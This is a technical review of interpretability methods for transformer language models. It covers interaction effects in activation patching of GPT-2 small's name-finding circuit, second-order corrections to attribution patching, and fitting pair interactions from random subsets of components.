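The name-finding circuit shows INT for heads whose functions researchers already know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table gives some of the heads, with ranks from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
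|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

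Inserting the clean output of head 9.9 into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers it by only 0.294, because later components make up for most of the loss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this pattern of a positive PIE and a negative INT "backup compensation". It appears in all three name movers and in the four backup heads that behave like them.

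Heimersheim and Nanda expected backups to cause limited trouble for noising because self-repair typically restores about 70% of an effect, which should leave the other 30% visible. For head 9.9, only 11% of the effect remains. For head 9.6, the effect's sign reverses, so noising makes a head that supplies the right answer look like the third most harmful in the model.

The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. The S-inhibition heads are similar, although their PIE reaches 0.25. These heads pass on information about the repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the rest of the circuit to act on. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, but the top 26 by PIE include only one of them.

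Denoising can detect such heads. Zhang and Nanda also used denoising, but they corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which left a repeated name in the prompt. They detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two main induction heads, but only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and the "Mary" instead, they found all three name movers in nearly every version of the test. The near-zero PIE values therefore depend on the corrupted prompt as well as on what the heads do.

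The harmful heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have a negative PIE and a positive INT. They lower the right answer's score in both runs, but by less when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt.

All these values are averages. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than its average. With 1,000 pairs the averages are precise, but a head's typical pattern may not describe what it does on a particular prompt.

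### Why removing every head costs less than removing 26

When researchers patch several components together, interactions between those components also affect the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

joint noising effect = sum of PIEs + sum of INTs + sum of cross-interactions.

The cross-interactions are the interactions from the study of self-repair, for every group of two or more patched components. They have the same sign as the removal interaction, so a redundant pair has a negative INT but a positive cross-interaction.

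For the 26 heads of the name-finding circuit, the published PIE values add up to 3.51 and the INT values to 2.15, so the effects of noising each head separately total 5.66. Noising all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. The cross-interactions within the circuit therefore total about −0.91, which means that dependence between these heads outweighs redundancy.

Noising all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by only 3.68. Noising part of the set lowers it more, and did so on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

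The figure of 3.68 has a simple explanation. If every head has its corrupted output, no information about the clean names can reach the last word, so the model produces the same output as in the corrupted run. That prompt mentions neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model should have little preference between them. Noising only the 26 circuit heads, by contrast, reverses the model's preference from "Mary" to "John".

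The other 118 heads account for the difference. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally help. Noising them after the circuit raises it by 1.08, so without the circuit they push towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the change from one effect to the other:

−1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't identify what these heads do. The heads may favour names that occur more often, which would support "John" when nothing marks the repeated name as the one to avoid.

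This matters for faithfulness scores, which also depend on a joint intervention. The 1.44 is the circuit's faithfulness gap under this method, about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported with mean ablation. The gap measures how much the other heads matter while the circuit works, and would not have revealed that their effect reverses once the circuit fails.

Zhang and Nanda found that joint and separate effects also differ under denoising. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times, respectively, the peak from summing the effects of restoring each layer separately. They suggest that a group of layers may carry out a computation that no single layer can, or that restoring a whole group stops corrupted information from passing between its members. These ratios are based on probability, a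 measure that can itself create interactions, but joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher in their other settings too.

### What pairs of components add to the AND/OR picture

INT measures a head's interaction with everything around it, so two heads can have the same INT for different reasons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measured cross-interactions between pairs of heads from known groups.

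All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative cross-interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. Removing one head in a pair therefore reduces the damage done by removing the other. Heimersheim and Nanda would expect this of an AND gate, because the S-inhibition heads depend on information from the earlier heads.

The negative name movers also have a positive INT, but all eight of their pairs with S-inhibition heads had positive cross-interactions. Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by 10.7 (from −1.25 to −0.62) and 11.10 (from −0.83 to −0.41). Much of their harm evidently depends on the S-inhibition heads working. One could still call this an AND gate whose output counts against the right answer, but you can't tell this from the sign of INT alone.

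In the year-comparison circuit, pairwise measurements showed that MLP 2 partly does the same work as MLP 1 and MLP 3. Removing MLP 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 0.216, so the cross-interaction was +0.216. MLP 2 and MLP 3 also had a positive cross-interaction. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had described the early MLP layers as mostly a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it, which would make every cross-interaction negative. The positive signs didn't depend on the replacement value. With values from individual prompts instead of averages, the cross-interaction between MLP 1 and MLP 2 was +0.194.

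### Whether the backups respond to the name movers

If the eight known backups take over from the name movers, noising the backups should have a larger effect after the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this for only some of the backups.

| Backup head | Behaviour | INT | Cross-interaction with the three name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | −0.368 | −0.015 |
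| 10.1 | Like a name mover | −0.146 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.100 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | −0.132 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | −0.074 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.015 | +0.066 |
| 11.2 | Favours "John" | +0.002 | +0.596 |
| 9.7 | Lowers the second "John" | +0.181 | +0.028 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly interact with them. Head 11.2 changes the most, hurting performance in the intact model (−0.36) but helping after the name movers are removed (+0.24). This seems to conflict with the results of Gong and colleagues, whose co-ablation method ranked the eight backup heads well above most others.

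The replacement value probably isn't the main reason. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from matched prompts with three unrelated names. But co-ablation ranked the backups at least as well with averages or values from other prompts as it did with zeros. Those values came from random positions in ordinary name-task prompts, so this check doesn't exactly reproduce Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method.

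The two studies also measure different changes in the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the signed change in the logit difference, so increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. Gong and colleagues square the changes across the whole vocabulary, which prevents cancellation. In their measurements, less than 1% of each backup's squared effect lies in the direction that separates the right name from the wrong one. A backup's effect could therefore grow a lot by one measure and hardly at all by the other.

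When Gong and colleagues did use the logit difference, the two studies' results for the group largely agreed. Removing the name movers increased the average drop in logit difference from removing one backup by 0.056, and the eight cross-interactions in the table average 0.13. The group average can increase even if three of its members don't change, and most of the increase in the table comes from heads 11.2 and 10.2.

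Another difference is between direct and total effects. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after the knockout. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups' combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are missing, an increase of 1.11, compared with about 0.45 for the summed effects of removing each backup separately. Later components seem to absorb much of the change, so a head's direct contribution to the answer can grow without its removal having a much larger total effect.

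Head 9.0 can't respond to the removal of name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, because the first two are in the same layer and the third is in a later one. Removing them can change how later components use head 9.0's output, but it can't make the head more active.

The choice of output measure and the distinction between direct and total effects explain more of the contrast than the replacement value does. Confirming this would require computing both scores for each head on the same prompts with the same replacements. The results already suggest that "backup name mover" covers heads with different roles. Some contribute more after the name movers are removed, while others do similar work even when the name movers are intact.

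Harmful head 10.7 may contribute more to compensation than the eight backups combined. Its noising effect rises from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27 when the name movers are removed. This change of 1.52 is larger than the sum of the eight backups' cross-interactions, which is 1.06. The result fits the view that much of self-repair consists of components no longer opposing the answer.

### Whether to remove interaction or report it

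INT makes a component's measured effect depend on the state of the others, so a researcher who wants to describe each component separately has a reason to remove it. The two practical ways to do this both have drawbacks. Ranking by PIE discards heads whose effects depend on the rest of the circuit. Using more similar prompts shrinks INT, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of introducing new ones, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 by NIE, including head 5.5, which had ranked second.

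Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT as a result in its own right, as epidemiologists sometimes do. They cite a study of infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older people, so a single average would describe neither group. Similarly, an NIE of 0.294 describes head 9.9 poorly without the PIE of 2.575.

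This recommendation is sensible and takes little extra work to follow. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, noising takes 146 runs per pair of prompts, including the clean and corrupted runs. Adding denoising brings the total to 290. Researchers should also state the corrupted prompt and the output measure, because changing either can change INT.

INT is harder to interpret than to measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match its sign to the roles of heads because earlier researchers had divided this circuit into groups with distinct functions. In a model where many components share several functions, INT would mix their relationships. Researchers also can't use INT to decide which components to remove jointly. Among the eight backups, 10.10 has the most negative INT but almost no interaction with the name movers, while 11.2 has an INT close to zero but the strongest interaction with them.

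## Correcting gradient estimates with second derivatives

Running the model a few hundred times per pair of prompts is practical for the heads of GPT-2 small, but larger models and smaller components soon require too many runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a token position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, each of which needs a separate activation patching run. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which treats the output as a linear function of each component's activation. Second derivatives can correct part of the resulting error. But for a single component, the correction takes more computation than measuring the effect exactly, so it is only worthwhile if much of the same calculation can be used for many components.

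### A straight-line estimate for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating every single-component patch from three passes through the model. Two forward passes record the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. A backward pass, the procedure that training uses to find gradients, then calculates how fast the output measure changes with each activation. If a is the component's current activation, a′ its value on the other prompt and g the gradient at a, the estimated effect is

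g · δ, where δ = a′ − a.

The dot product multiplies each number in δ by its slope and adds up the results. One backward pass supplies the slopes for all components, so estimating the effects of more components takes almost no extra computation. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at every position in a 100-token prompt.

The gradient estimate assumes that the slope stays the same for the whole change. Suppose the output measure is M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), which rises and then levels off, and the patch moves a from 0 to 2. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2, but the true change is only 0.865.

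On the name task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, but poor for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. Nanda recommended using the method to generate hypotheses to test with real patches. Overestimates then do little harm because testing catches them, but underestimates can go unnoticed because researchers may never test a component that looks unimportant.

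### Earlier repairs

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of underestimates. One is saturated attention. When a token with a lead of 10 gets nearly all the attention, as in the earlier softmax example, the softmax is almost flat. The gradient predicts that removing the whole lead will lower the token's share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the share falls to 50%. To correct this, they recompute the softmax for each changed query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

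Gradient estimates can also miss a component's effect when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 5 to the output directly and subtracts 4.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 2%, the estimated total is 0.002, a fiftieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the sizes of the estimates. When they block the layer responsible for the cancellation, the estimate is the direct effect of 5. This helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts.

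AtP\* combines both remedies. It ranks components, and the top-ranked ones are then patched to measure their actual effects. Patching random groups of the remaining components gives an estimate of how large an effect the ranking might have missed, but this estimate assumes that the effects within a group roughly add up.

Integrated gradients, an older technique, measures the slope at several points on the straight path from a to a′ and averages the results. With enough points, the average slope times δ equals the true change. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies it to edges and finds that five points are enough in practice. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one adjusted using the gradients to avoid flat regions.

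Moving one head at a time while holding the others fixed recovers that head's own patching effect, but requires a separate set of runs for each head. Moving all components at once, as in the version for edges, requires only a few runs for the whole model. Each slope then also depends on how far the other components have moved, so this method measures something other than a head's own patching effect.

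### Adding the second-derivative term

*When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, keeps the gradient at the starting point and adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

true change ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, has almost 17 million entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers, but the software can compute the correction without building it. It calculates the single number g · δ, treating δ as a constant, and then takes the gradient of that number. The result is Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, and its dot product with δ gives the term we need.

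For example, suppose a component writes two numbers, a₁ and a₂, both equal to 1, and the output is a₁ × a₂. A patch adds 2 to a₁ and 3 to a₂. The gradient g is (a₂, a₁), so the first-order estimate is g · δ = 2a₂ + 3a₁ = 5. Differentiating 2a₂ + 3a₁ with respect to a₁ and a₂ gives Hδ = (3, 2), and half its dot product with δ is ½(2 × 3 + 3 × 2) = 6. The corrected estimate is 5 + 6 = 11, which is exact, since the output rises from 1 to 3 × 4 = 12.

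The correction is exact here because the third derivatives of a product of two numbers are all zero. On a curve that levels off, it can overshoot. For M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), the second derivative at 0 is −1, so the corrected estimate for a move from 0 to 2 is 2 − ½ × 2² = 0. This is slightly closer to the true change of 0.86 than the first-order estimate of 2, but it makes the component appear to have no effect. For a move from 0 to 4, the correction increases the error: the true change is 0.98, the first-order estimate is 4 and the corrected estimate is −4.

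Zhang and Wang solve this by splitting the change into K equal steps and recalculating both derivatives at the start of each step. With two steps, the first goes from a = 0 to a = 1 and contributes 1 − ½ = 0.5. At a = 1 the slope has fallen to 0.368 and the second derivative is −0.368, so the second step adds 0.368 − 0.184 = 0.184.

| Method | Estimated change in M from a = 0 to a = 2 |
|---|---|
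| Gradient only | 2 |
| Second-order, 1 step | 0 |
| Second-order, 2 steps | 0.684 |
| Second-order, 5 steps | 0.839 |
| True change | 0.865 |

The error is at most L‖δ‖³/(6K²), where K is the number of steps and L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian H changes along the path. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the error bound to a quarter.

Each second-order step takes two backward passes, so two steps take four. With four passes, integrated gradients gives a better estimate in this example. Averaging the slopes at the midpoints of four equal intervals gives 0.856, compared with 0.684 for two second-order steps.

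### Curvature in the component and in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang tried correcting gradient estimates for the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function f, and found that this gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. The curvature of the whole network, measured from the neuron's input to the final output, differed from this local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66 across three models, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how later layers respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly found that INT comes from curvature in the later layers.

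The evidence is less clear for neurons than for attention heads. If z is the neuron's input and M is the output as a function of what the neuron writes, the chain rule gives

second derivative with respect to z = M″ × f′(z)² + M′ × f″(z).

The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe uses f″(z) without multiplying it by M′, the neuron's effect on the output, so it may fail partly because it is wrongly scaled.

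Their results also suggest that the activation function f matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% when they patched the neuron's input and only 4.3% when they patched its output. The main difference is whether the change passes through f. The second-order correction lowered these errors to 11.7% and 4.0%. But researchers can avoid most of the problem by taking the gradient at the neuron's output, as Kramár and colleagues do. Replacing the neuron's input with its value from another prompt has exactly the same effect on the model as replacing its output, but the straight-line estimate is more accurate at the output.

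### Flagging unreliable estimates

To find the estimates that need correcting, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|.

A score near 0 means curvature hardly changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. In the move from 0 to 2, the estimate and the correction both have size 2, so R is 1. Their procedure is to screen all components with attribution patching and correct the estimates only for those with a high score.

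On 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than 50%. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The score's AUC was 0.70, but it rose above 0.97 when the quarter of components with the smallest true effects was excluded, so most of the score's mistakes concern components that have little effect.

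On the name task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, reportedly with 28% of the computation. This saving is doubtful because the numerator of the score R is the one-step correction itself, so anyone who has calculated R for a component already has its correction. Flagging can still save computation if the next stage is more demanding, such as a five-step correction or a real patch.

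### Accuracy on models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with the effects of real patches in five families of models. They swapped the names in the name task and replaced one token with a random one in the factual and year-comparison prompts. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

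| Model and task | Gradient only | 1 step | 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
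| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The best result on a large model came from the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, where five steps removed 82% of the error. The overshoot from the worked example also occurred in a real model, Pythia-410M. With one step, the error more than doubled, and with five it fell slightly below the uncorrected figure.

Estimates on the factual task hardly improve, and curvature alone can't explain why. Both methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, yet on Gemma-2-2B both leave an error of about 41%. On the name task in Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of 10 raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.3% to 18.5%. Either the output changes very abruptly between the two activations, or the estimates and the real patches measure slightly different things.

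The five largest effects are also harder to estimate than most. Across all heads tested in GPT-2 small, the median error was 5.1% before correction and 1.3% after one step. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 7.4% to 0.8%.

Five second-order steps and ten points of integrated gradients both take ten backward passes per head. With equal compute, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order method was slightly better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report beating AtP\*, but they used their own implementation and describe how it corrects for cancellation differently than Kramár and colleagues do, so this result is weak evidence about the original method.

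### What better estimates do for circuits

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small shows how a poor estimate can distort a circuit. It is one of the previous-token heads that Wang and colleagues found, although Zhang and Wang list it as a duplicate-token head. In their tests on the name task, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, so the procedure would have flagged it.

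The correction changed the ranking only slightly. Of the 20 heads with the largest true effects on this task, attribution patching put 19 in its top 20, and the corrected version put all 20 there. The rank correlation over all 144 heads didn't improve. The gain was larger on the year comparison, where five steps raised the overlap between the estimated and true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%, compared with 73.0% for integrated gradients.

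Zhang and Wang also ranked edges and scored the resulting circuits on the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues. On the name task in GPT-2, the CPR was 1.19 for plain gradients, 1.83 for integrated gradients and 2.24 for the five-step correction. The two baselines are close to the 1.20 and 1.85 that Mueller and colleagues reported, so the comparison is fair. The CMD, where lower is better, was 0.035, 0.032 and 0.025 for the same three methods. The five-step correction beat both baselines on both scores in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was the name task in Gemma-2-2B, where integrated gradients had a CPR of 3.29 and the correction only 2.15.

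The correction may be unnecessary for learned features. In two layers of GPT-2 small, it reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the uncorrected estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects.

### When an exact patch is cheaper

Correcting the estimate for one component on its own takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Patching the component takes only one forward pass and measures the effect exactly, so it is the better choice if every component needs its own Hessian-vector product.

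Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because each of its 1,024 heads needs its own passes. They report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task for a one-step correction on the large models. Using two backward passes per head instead of ten would only reduce 25 days to five, so the rest of the reduction presumably comes from a shortcut they describe for sharing work between components. The software changes all the components together, calculates one joint product and reads off each component's part.

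The shortcut divides the joint effect among the components instead of measuring each component's separate effect. Component i's part of the joint product contains the term we want, δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, but also δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every other component j. Suppose Y = A × B, with both equal to 1. Removing A alone lowers Y by 1. The gradient already estimates this correctly, so the isolated correction is 0, as it should be. The joint product adds ½ to the estimate for each component, so removing either one appears to lower Y by only ½. These two estimated drops add up to 1, the drop from removing both.

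These extra terms can be large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measured them on the name task in Qwen3-8B. The combined size of a head's cross terms was a median of 5.8 times the size of its own curvature among 32 heads, and 77.2 times among all 1,152.

Several components' curvatures can be estimated from one joint product without bias from cross terms by first multiplying each component's change by +1 or −1 at random. In A × B, equal signs give a cross term of +1 and opposite signs give −1, so the average is 0, which is A's true curvature. Larger cross terms make the estimate noisier, so it needs more samples.

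The same paper, which shares both authors with the earlier one, also gives the strongest case against second-order corrections based on computing time. It reports the time needed to estimate the effects of all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B on the name task. The methods in the middle rows corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimated effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
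|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Second-order, 1 step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Second-order, 5 steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points | 1.31% | 74 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patch every neuron | 0 | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336. Real patches are easy to run in large batches, and in a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 patches. These times depend on the software, and better batching of the Hessian-vector products would narrow the gap. The errors don't depend on the software, and the second-order methods were barely more accurate than the gradient.

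Zhang and colleagues instead propose Guided-AP, which uses 256 real patches per layer. It first patches 64 neurons with large, medium and small estimated effects, then adds the median error of those estimates to every unmeasured estimate. This improves most of them because errors on one prompt often have the same sign. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates. On three tasks, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using only real patches for the same amount of time.

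### Cross terms between components

Even a perfect correction of this kind gives only the effect of changing one component by itself. If researchers patch n components together, the second-order estimate must also include a cross term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every pair. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out and say that measuring them would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products.

There are n(n − 1)/2 cross terms among n components, but n Hessian-vector products should be enough to compute them all. A product that uses only component j's change, with the gradient taken with respect to every component, contains j's cross terms with all the others. For the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, that means 144 products instead of 10,296. To measure only how much a particular set matters as a whole, one product that uses all of the set's changes together gives the sum of its cross terms. But no number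 of products at the starting point can reveal a backup such as the one in min(1, A + B).

Ernst and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute higher-order terms explicitly across thousands of neurons. They avoid the cross terms by recalculating the gradient after making a change. In their example, a signal x goes through two routes whose values are then multiplied, so the output is x². One intervention adds δ₁ to x before the routes split, and another adds δ₂ to one of the routes. When x, δ₁ and δ₂ equal 1, the output rises from 1 to (1 + 1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6, a change of 5. The original gradients predict a change of 2 for the first intervention and 1 for the second, or 3 in total.

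If the second intervention is already in place, the gradient for the first rises from 2 to 3, and the predicted total becomes 4. The increase is the cross term δ₁δ₂. The prediction is still 1 too low because it omits the first intervention's own curvature, δ₁². The single-component correction includes δ₁² but omits δ₁δ₂, so it also predicts 4.

In practice, Ernst and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the whole set of neurons and the strength of each intervention over up to 50 steps, rather than adding one neuron at a time. It recalculates the gradients as it goes and repeats the search from ten starting points. They tested it on Llama 3.2 (3B) with six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, where the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. Changing 64 neurons produced the right answer 66% of the time without this refinement and 89% with it.

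Part of the gain may come from the refined version being able to scale each of the 64 neurons separately, rather than from accounting for interactions. The unrefined version scaled them all by the same factor. The scaling was also meant to make the model do a task, so the result doesn't show how much each neuron contributes when the model does the task unaided.

Recalculating gradients after removing a component can detect a backup, which no correction at the starting point can do. For example, if the output is min(1, A + B), both gradients are 0 while A and B are present. Once A is removed, lowering B lowers the output by the same amount. But the initial gradients don't indicate that A should be removed, so researchers need other evidence to decide where to start.

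## Testing whether pairs of components need to be measured together

Measuring pairs of components takes extra runs, which are worthwhile if they improve predictions of unmeasured interventions. To test this, researchers can fit the measured effects with and without pair terms, then compare how well the two fits predict interventions left out of the fitting. Several studies from 2026 used this test or measured pairs directly, and their results range from no detectable benefit to interactions dozens of times larger than the separate effects.

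### Estimating effects from random subsets

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Vijay Erramilli changes random subsets of components and works out the separate effects from the results. Let aᵢ be 1 if a run removes component i and 0 if it doesn't. The additive model predicts

cost of removal = Σ aᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the unknown effect of component i. Suppose that removing components 2 and 5 costs 3, removing 2 and 7 costs 4, and removing 5 and 7 costs 5. The only solution is x₂ = 1, x₅ = 2 and x₇ = 3, although no run removed a component by itself. The pair model adds a term aᵢaⱼΓᵢⱼ for every two components. This term counts only when a run removes both, so Γᵢⱼ corresponds to the removal interaction.

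If only a few components matter, measuring subsets of them together can take fewer runs than measuring each one separately. Erramilli divided a small transformer into 32 parts by layer and token position. Twelve subset measurements were enough to predict the effects of new subsets with an R² of 0.935, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Four of the parts accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. A fitting method that didn't look for a few large effects needed 32 measurements to do as well, the same number as testing each part separately.

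The subsets have to vary enough to distinguish the terms. If every run removes components i and j together or leaves both in place, then aᵢ, aⱼ and aᵢaⱼ are always equal, and the data can't show which term is responsible. The pair model may still fit those runs perfectly, but testing it on subsets that remove only one of the two components would reveal the problem.

Erramilli's rule justifies pair terms only if the errors on held-out subsets are larger than the measurement noise and the pair terms reliably reduce them. When the simpler model comes from gradients, a single scale factor may be enough to correct the errors without pair terms. In the same small transformer, gradient estimates predicted large changes with an R² of 0.818, and multiplying them all by one fitted number raised this to 0.960. A poor first-order prediction therefore doesn't by itself justify measuring pairs.

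Components can also interact even when an additive model fits well. Take Y = min(1, A + B), where A and B are each 1 when present and 0 when removed, and all four combinations are equally likely. The outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the best additive fit is 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B. This fit explains two thirds of the variance, but it predicts that removing A from the intact system lowers the output by 0.5, when the output actually stays the same.

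Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove a general result that explains this. If each component is present half the time, independently of the others, a component with average effect e adds e²/4 to the variance, while a pair with average interaction I adds only I²/16. In the example, each component has an average effect of ½ and the interaction has size 1, so the two components and their interaction each add 1/16. The interaction therefore accounts for only a third of the variance, even though it is twice as large as each component's average effect.

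### A test with planted interactions

Erramilli first tested the pair model on an artificial response function with 64 components, where the correct answer was known. Two components had separate effects. One pair had an effect only when both components changed, and another simulated redundancy. The full pair model has 64 single terms and 2,016 pair terms, but only the four terms for those two components and two pairs should be nonzero.

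All the first-order methods had a held-out R² below 0.5, even with 256 measurements and little noise. More measurements wouldn't have helped, because these methods have no term for interactions between two components. The pair model predicted new subsets almost perfectly.

It also needed far fewer runs than testing every pair. With 64 to 72 subset measurements, depending on the size of the changes, it reached an R² of at least 0.95 and found at least 99% of the planted pairs. Alternatively, 12 to 24 Hessian-vector products plus the gradient were enough. Finding the right pairs was easier than estimating their strength. With the larger changes, the method still identified the pairs at four times the highest noise level at which its predictions remained accurate.

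The test conditions favoured the pair model because only four terms mattered, the response contained no interactions among three or more components, and the correct pairs were among the candidates. The test shows that the fitting method works under these conditions, but a trained network may not meet them.

### The most useful pair of groups in the name task

Erramilli used the three name movers, eight backup name movers and two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. He measured 240 subsets of these 13 heads on 256 pairs of names, replacing each removed head with its average output. The simplest model of the results gave each group its own curve for the effect of removing more of its heads. The other models added terms for how the number of heads removed from one group changes the effect of removing heads from another.

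| Interactions included | Average held-out error, in logits | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name movers with backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Name movers with negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups with negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| All three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers reduced the error by about a third. It also reduced the error in all 200 other splits of the subsets into fitting and test data.

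Removing whole groups of heads shows why this interaction matters. Averaged over eight versions of the prompt, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, while removing the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would raise it by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, so the removal interaction is +1.830. The negative heads act against a signal from the name movers, and the two groups aren't backups for each other. Removing the negative heads therefore makes little difference once that signal is gone, much as with head 10.7 in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

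The backup interaction is also large when whole groups are removed. On one prompt template, removing the name movers lowered performance by 0.463, removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, and removing both lowered it by 1.869. But adding a term for this interaction barely improved predictions for random subsets, probably because few of them removed most of both groups. Whether a pair term is needed therefore depends on which interventions researchers want to predict, since a model that works well for typical subsets can still fail badly when both groups are removed entirely.

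This experiment compared three pairs of groups, not all 78 pairs of heads, and it relied on earlier research to define the groups. The held-out comparison used only one prompt template. When all three groups were removed under mean ablation, the pair terms left a three-way interaction of 0.319 logits unaccounted for.

### Models in which pair terms added little

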